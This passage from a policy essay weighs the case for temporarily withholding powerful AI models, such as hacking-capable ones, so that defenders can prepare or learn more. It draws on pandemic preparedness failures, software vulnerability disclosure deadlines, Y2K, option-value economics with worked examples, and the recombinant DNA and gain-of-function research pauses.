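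HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists what went wrong. Officials were unsure who was in charge, and HHS had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It didn't have the more than $10 billion it would have needed immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories couldn't make enough masks, needles or medicines, and in a pandemic other countries would compete for the same imports.

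HHS dated the report January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. The White House later pointed to an executive order on influenza vaccines and a request for more money for pandemic threats, neither of which dealt with the shortage of masks.

Officials can't fairly be blamed for not building factories in the five months between the exercise and the first case, but they had wasted much more time before the exercise. The majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022), who were Democrats but blamed several administrations, found that the government had never replaced the protective equipment it sent out from the national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic. In January 2020 the stockpile held 12.5 million N95 masks, many of them expired, while the government estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7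 billion. One of the main emergency funds had been almost empty since 2012.

Even when the danger was obvious, a lack of money and factories caused further delay. The administration asked Congress for emergency funds on 24 February, a month after the first confirmed case, and signed its first large mask contracts on 21 March. By the end of May, manufacturers had delivered less than 2% of the 598 million masks ordered.

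The exercise did help some participants. In CNA's podcast *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, state officials describe how the exercise's lessons shaped their response. A state health department can change its own plans fairly quickly, whereas replacing the stockpile or opening a mask factory needs money from Congress or a long-term contract.

### After COVID-19

Even COVID-19, which killed more than a million Americans, did not end the neglect. By 2025 the government was cutting pandemic funding again. According to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026), states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion of it since January 2025. Some of that money was for fighting COVID-19 itself and would have ended anyway.

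Congress rejected many of the deepest cuts the administration proposed for 2026 and kept the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) budget at about $9.1 billion. But by May 2026 the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff than in late 2024, a fall of 28%, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The organisation campaigns for public health funding, but it makes a good point that work can stop even when the budget stays level.

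The decline began before those cuts and went beyond the United States. *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that investment in research on pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments was still falling in 2024. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) adds that development aid has fallen to its lowest level since 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries affected, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board's mandate ends this year, and governments have not yet set up the permanent monitor it wants as its successor.

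### Deadlines in software

Software companies also neglect dangers that mostly harm other people, but researchers can hurry them by reporting a flaw privately and setting a date to publish the details. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) works out the best date. It shows that vendors usually release patches later than would be best for society, because customers bear much of the damage, and that a shorter deadline can correct this.

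A simplified example shows how. Suppose that a patch costs the vendor a/T to make if it takes T days, so hurrying is expensive, and that customers lose L dollars a day until the patch comes out. The total cost is

a/T + LT,

which is lowest when T = √(a/L). Say this is 45 days. If the vendor bears only a quarter of its customers' losses, it will instead minimise a/T + LT/4, and will take 90 days.

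Now suppose the researcher promises to publish the flaw on day 45. Publication helps attackers, so customers lose money faster after that day. If they lose it at least four times as fast, the vendor's cheapest choice is to release the patch on day 45. Publishing the flaw immediately would expose customers while the vendor was still working on the patch, and never publishing it would let the vendor take the full 90 days.

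Software vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Telang and two colleagues (2010) tracked flaws recorded by a US coordination centre. After a flaw became public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If the daily chance were otherwise constant, an average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

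The threat of exposure may be enough to prompt improvement. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reports that vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported to them under this rule between 2019 and 2021. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, when vendors missed only one deadline. The limit was 90 days throughout, so it can't by itself explain why repairs got faster. But vendors almost always finished before the details came out, so a believable deadline can produce improvement that might otherwise have required exposure.

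Most of these vendors were large companies with paid security staff. A deadline helps less with volunteers like those who received thousands of reports in 2026, because it doesn't give them more hours to work.

### The year 2000 problem

The best-known deadline in computing was 1 January 2000. To save memory, programmers had often stored years as two digits, so a program might read 00 as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. Nobody could be sure how many banks, power stations and hospitals relied on such programs.

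The Year 2000 computer problem had a deadline that everyone knew could not move. The US government told its agencies to repair their most important systems by 31 March 1999, and 92% of those systems were ready by then. Congressman Stephen Horn published letter grades for each agency. The Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem.

Very little went wrong with Y2K, and people still argue about whether the money spent preparing for it was wasted. The economist John Quiggin (2005) pointed out in *The Y2K scare* that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the work reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Some of the errors that got through were serious. A program at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages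 and gave 154 pregnant women incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The sceptics are probably right about many minor systems, which would have been cheaper to repair after they failed. Their argument is weaker when applied to banks and power grids, where one failure might have caused others. Either way, the fixed date got people to do the work, but it didn't limit them to the work that mattered.

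The year 2000 computer fault had a known date, which few AI dangers have. Engineers could also test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, and no attacker was looking for the systems they had missed. A restriction on an AI model may end early if a substitute appears, or late if the developer keeps extending it.

### Would people have neglected the danger anyway?

People often fail to prepare whether or not a restriction is in place, so we can't blame the restriction for all the neglect that happens during it. Critics of delay can point to Hong Kong, where successful containment probably discouraged older people from getting vaccinated. But American officials neglected the mask stockpile for ten years when no one was holding back a pandemic.

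The complacency argument therefore needs a comparison with what people would have done after an immediate release. *Always Account for Adaptation*, a Substack essay, suggests they would have done a lot. Its author remembers stocking up on beans in a Helsinki supermarket in early 2020, when nobody else seemed worried, and finding the shelf empty a week later. The essay argues that many organisations have poor computer security because attacks on them have been rare, and that they could improve it cheaply and quickly if attacks became common. It accepts that such adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, arrive suddenly and belong to only a few people.

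This seems right for protections that people can adopt in an afternoon, such as a second login step, but much less convincing for protections that take months to build. American officials were already alarmed in March 2020, but they still had to wait until May for the first masks from their new contracts.

So a delay is most useful for slow work, which people can't rush once the danger arrives, but slow work is also the easiest to put off. How much complacency a delay adds probably depends on how long people expect it to last. Hong Kong's residents had some reason to expect containment to last indefinitely, whereas the vendors that hear from Project Zero know they have 90 days.

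### Would an early disaster have helped?

A small disaster might end complacency sooner than a warning would. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests that small AI accidents can be a good sign because they show that people are experimenting and learning, but that the harm from learning this way could become too great.

The American record gives little reason to count on such lessons. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties that suffered more damage got significantly more relief but not significantly more preparedness spending, even though, until 1995, one federal programme directed preparedness money to places that had just had a disaster. Officials at the federal disaster agency told the researchers that emphasis had shifted from preparedness towards relief partly because, after disasters such as Hurricane Andrew, critics focused on the government's failures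 in helping victims.

When a disaster does lead to more preparation, people may prepare for the wrong thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal preparedness spending in the three years before an election roughly doubled, from $1.75 to $3.55 per person. Grants to fire departments, most of them related to terrorism, accounted for all the growth. Other preparedness spending fell by two thirds, from $1.59 to $0.53 per person.

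Improvements that follow a disaster may not last either. After Ebola, the White House set up an office to coordinate responses to epidemics, then folded it into another office in 2018. CIDRAP's *New report notes lack of progress toward HHS emergency-preparedness goals* reports that HHS had not carried out 91 of 155 recommendations from Congress's auditors, who had found weaknesses in its handling of emergencies for more than a decade.

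This weakens the case for relying on exposure. The single-release model assumes that exposure-driven improvement continues once it starts, but some of the improvement after COVID-19 reversed within five years. An early AI disaster might prompt a few good repairs, but it might also prompt a hurried ban on the wrong models, followed by the same neglect.

### How to make people use a delay

If a developer plans to withhold a hacking model for six months so that hospitals can prepare, it should publish the date on which the restriction will end, because people who expect it to last forever have little reason to hurry. However, attackers can plan around the date too, and a substitute may arrive sooner than the developer expects, as GLM-5.3 did. Defenders should treat the published date as a deadline that may come early and do the most valuable work first.

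Somebody also has to name specific tasks and decide who will do them. If a software company and 400 hospitals have to install a particular patch by 1 March, it will be clear whether they did, which isn't true of a goal like "improving hospital security". Some of the confusion in Crimson Contagion arose because departments had plans but didn't know which of them was responsible for what.

The money should be available before the restriction starts. In 2020, the US government signed its first large mask contracts two months after the first confirmed COVID-19 case, and a similar wait would use up a third of a six-month restriction. If maintainers and hospital technicians have to apply for grants after the restriction begins, it may end before they get paid.

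Progress reports should count working protection, such as patches that hospitals have installed and staff who can restore a network, rather than budgets or published plans. The CDC kept its budget in 2026 but lost more than a quarter of its staff. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for pandemic preparedness. An outside team should check the counts, preferably by trying to break into the networks of a sample of hospitals.

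Finally, everyone needs to know in advance what will happen if a task is late. If the developer extends the restriction each time, the software company has no reason to hurry. If the developer releases the model anyway, patients suffer for the company's delay. It would be better to make the company pay a contractor to finish the patch, and to have hospitals disconnect any machine that still lacks it. A short extension can be sensible when the work is nearly done. Project Zero allows 14 extra days, but only if the vendor expects to release its patch in that time.

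## Keeping the choice open: option value and irreversible release

A delay can be valuable even if defenders repair nothing, because people may use it to find out whether a release would be dangerous. Nobody can recall open weights, but a developer that waits can still publish them later. In the 1970s, economists studying wild land worked out the value of keeping such a choice open.

### Why waiting can beat a good bet

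Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs. They found that if people cannot undo a project and will know more about its effects later, it can be right to wait even if the project looks worthwhile on average today. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument for a piece of land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore. Let B(0) be the future benefit of the land if people preserve it and B(1) the future benefit if they develop it. Both are uncertain, and E means the average over all possible futures. Someone who waits but learns nothing has to pick whichever choice is better on average, and gets

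max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}.

Someone who waits and learns the truth can pick the better choice in each possible future, and gets

E[max{B(0), B(1)}].

Learning can't make this person worse off, because they could always ignore what they learned. But someone who develops the land today gets E[B(1)] whether or not they later learn the truth, because they have no decision left to make. So the prospect of learning raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of acting now unchanged.

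Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of corn, found in remote Mexican mountains, that breeders might use to create corn that grows back every year. In their example, which uses partly invented figures, developing the plant's habitat would bring an average of $3.1 billion in future benefits, and preserving it only $0.8 billion. Yet the option to decide later is worth $328 million, because the plant might turn out to be extremely valuable. Immediate development is right only if its first-period benefits exceed those of preservation by at least $328 million.

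### A worked example

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or wait one period. The model has a 20% chance of being harmful. Releasing it is worth +40 if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful. Waiting reduces the benefit by 10. The units could be millions of dollars or any other common measure of benefit and harm.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
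| Publish now | +40 | −100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | +30 | 0 | 24 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | +30 | −100 | 4 |

Publishing now has positive expected value, but waiting is worth twice as much if the developer learns which kind of model it has, and only a third as much if it learns nothing. In the stopping rule for launches, waiting helped because it made the launch safer. Here waiting leaves the model just as dangerous, so the developer gains only from what it learns.

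Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule for a firm deciding when to invest: it should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information from waiting is worth. In the example, waiting loses 10 in 80% of cases, or 8 on average. The information avoids a loss of 100 in 20% of cases, which is worth 20. If waiting cost c instead of 10, it would be better than publishing now as long as

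0.8 × (40 − c) > 12,

which is true for any c below 25.

If the chance of harm were below about 9%, the developer should publish at once, because it would be waiting for information that would rarely change its decision. If the possible harm were −1,000 instead of −100, that threshold would drop to about 1%. Waiting is therefore easier to justify for a model that might help someone start a pandemic than for one that might help with fraud.

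Few studies settle such a question completely. Suppose that a study uncovers a harmful model with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 100 = 4 + 20q.

This is more than 12 only if q is above 40%. A developer that wants to wait for better evidence should be able to say which tests it will run and how likely they are to find a real problem.

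### Two measures of option value

Economists use "option value" for two different amounts, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains how they are related. Quasi-option value, the measure from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, is what learning adds for someone who waits. In the example it is 24 − 4, or 20. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, measured what the freedom to wait adds for someone who would otherwise have to choose now or never, which is 24 − 12, or 12.

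The two measures lead to the same decision if people use them correctly. A developer using quasi-option value should publish now only if doing so is worth more than the quasi-option value of 20 plus the 4 that a later release would be worth without any learning. Comparing the value of publishing now, which is 12 here, with the 20 alone can lead to the wrong decision. If the benefit of a safe release were 60 instead of 40, publishing now would be worth 28, which is more than the quasi-option value of 20, but waiting would be worth 40.

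Option value is also easy to count twice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that it is a correction to estimates that ignore the chance to learn, not a separate benefit. Someone who has already worked out that waiting is worth 24 shouldn't add another 20 because the release is irreversible.

Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some conclusions about option value need changing when people can choose any amount of development instead of all or nothing. A staged AI release is a choice of this kind, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the prospect of learning favours a smaller first stage.

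### Open weights and hosted access

Publishing a model's weights comes close to the irreversible act in the theory. A developer that only hosts a model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But it can't take back what people already got from the model, such as working exploits, stolen passwords, or answers a rival saved to train its own model.

Suppose the developer hosts the model for one period, watches what happens, and then publishes the weights if the model is safe. Hosting costs 4 of the benefit because some users need their own copy. If the model is harmful, attackers do 10 units of damage before the developer cuts them off. This plan is worth

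0.8 × 36 − 0.2 × 10 = 26.8,

slightly more than waiting. It stays ahead of waiting as long as the damage before withdrawal is below 24.

That figure depends on how fast the developer notices misuse and how much harm one user can do in the meantime. A week of ransomware attacks might stay below the limit, but one person who gets instructions for making a pathogen might exceed it, and cutting off the account afterwards wouldn't help. If somebody steals the weights of a harmful model and the full 100 units of damage follow, hosting is worth 8.8, which is less than publishing at once.

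Even a developer that never releases a model may lose its choice, because another developer may publish an equivalent one during the wait. Call the probability of this s. If it happens and the model is harmful, the harm occurs anyway, so waiting is worth 24 − 20s, which beats publishing now only if s is below 60%. For hacking models in 2026, a substitute appeared in about five months, so a year-long study would probably have come too late to affect the outcome.

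### Waiting can be irreversible too

Caution is not always right when one choice is permanent, because delay can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time cannot be reversed. If a restricted model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year sooner, releasing it later does not help the patients who died that year. The OECD likewise notes that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as the benefits it gives up.

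These deaths should count as a harm of waiting. In the example, if they and the other lost benefits came to more than 25, the developer should publish now despite the 20% chance of harm. Both kinds of loss are permanent, but a restriction stops causing deaths when it ends. Nobody can end an open release, so its harm can keep growing until defences improve.

Restriction also gives power to whoever has access. An intelligence agency that had the best hacking model to itself for a year could plant backdoors in foreign networks that a later public release wouldn't remove. A company could use the year to get so far ahead that its rivals never catch up. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if transformative AI is possible, the case for radical efforts to keep options open is overwhelmingly strong. But restricting a model to keep open the choice of whether to release it can close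 off other choices, including who will control the technology later.

A temporary restriction may also become permanent. If there were a 50% chance that officials would keep it in place even after learning the model was safe, waiting would be worth only 12, the same as publishing now.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer waits, learns nothing, and still believes that one more period will reveal the truth. The benefit of a safe release is now 30. Publishing is worth 4 and waiting again seems to be worth 16, so the developer waits. If it learns nothing again, publishing would be worth −4 and waiting seems to be worth 8, so it waits again. Two periods later the benefit is gone. Each decision was reasonable given what the developer believed, but after the first failure it should have become less confident that waiting would reveal the truth.

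### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The example assumes that the truth comes out during the wait. Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about whether it does.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology raises productivity growth in many sectors but may cause great damage through misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, and the damage is larger if more of the economy depends on the technology when the danger appears. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose. Without regulation, firms adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the suggested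 remedy, a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

Gans instead assumes in his model that regulators learn about harms by watching people use the technology, so a delay postpones the benefits without helping them learn about the harms. He therefore generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists harms that are hard to judge in a laboratory, including misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

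Both results appear in the worked example. If the developer learns the truth as time passes, waiting is worth 24 and publishing now is worth 12. If it learns the truth only from use, waiting is worth 4. Hosting is worth 26.8 in both cases, because the developer learns from use and can still change its mind.

Before a model is released, evaluators can measure whether it completes a simulated network attack, but not how many criminals will use it or how quickly hospitals will respond. Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985 between what people can learn in advance and what they can learn only by acting. An oil company can learn whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling, but scientists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann thought research could supply most of the information needed for environmental decisions.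 For cases where it can't, they asked how much development is needed to learn anything. If a few exploratory wells are enough, there is no reason to build the whole oil field to find out.

The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than the models suggest. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments rather than releasing everything at once, because experiments can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a similar policy by assuming that developers and regulators have different beliefs about the risks, and that the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Under these assumptions, a tax on expected harm doesn't produce the best outcome. The paper instead recommends that the regulator first decide whether to allow an immediate release or require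 a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm or must withdraw it.

Small trials are much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. If one user in a million would try to make a pathogen, a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Vetting the users lowers that chance further. A trial without such misuse is therefore weak evidence that a public release would be safe from it. Neither Gans's argument nor a sandbox removes the need to test directly what the model can do.

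### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have twice paused research partly to find out how dangerous it was, which gives some evidence on whether waiting produces knowledge.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but to keep putting off those they considered most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

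The pause lasted about seven months and produced hardly any data on the danger, because almost nobody was running the experiments that could have provided it. Scientists used the time to rank experiments by risk and develop safety measures, such as using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

Better evidence came after work resumed. In 1979, NIH researchers reported putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax its guidelines around the same time. So people learned about the danger mainly through cautious use, as Gans's model assumes, but the pause gave them time to work out how to be cautious.

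The moratorium had modest downsides and was probably worth it. We can't tell whether it prevented any accidents, because the disasters people feared never happened. It also had advantages that a restriction on an AI model may lack. Only a few laboratories could do the work, they agreed to stop, and everyone knew that a conference would soon decide what came next.

The guidelines that followed the pause lasted much longer than the pause itself. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them after nearly 50 years with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

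### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which alarmed many other scientists.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It let some of the affected projects continue after review. During the pause, it commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits and asked its biosecurity advisers for recommendations. In 2016 the advisers concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. NIH lifted the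 pause in December 2017, once a new system was in place for reviewing such projects before funding them.

Three years of waiting therefore produced a clearer idea of which experiments to worry about, but did much less to settle how likely an accident was. The risk assessment found too little information on human error in laboratories to estimate how often accidents would infect someone. The government could have gathered that information while the risky experiments were on hold, by collecting better accident records from other laboratories.

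The government adopted broader rules in 2024, but in May 2025, just as they were taking effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research. He gave officials 120 days to replace the rules, but they took more than 14 months.

The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent body reviews borderline projects and should normally send the funding agency a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency then decides. Purely computational research stays legal in most cases. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews.

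Some of the stopped work seems to have little to do with pandemics. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy was so unclear that it could be too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If so, the restriction also delays work that would reduce the danger.

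Officials must review the policy at least every four years, but the funding ban has no end date. What laboratories record in the meantime will largely determine whether the next review is better informed than the last. NIH's August proposal includes a draft form for reporting incidents, which could begin to supply the accident data that the 2014 pause did not produce.
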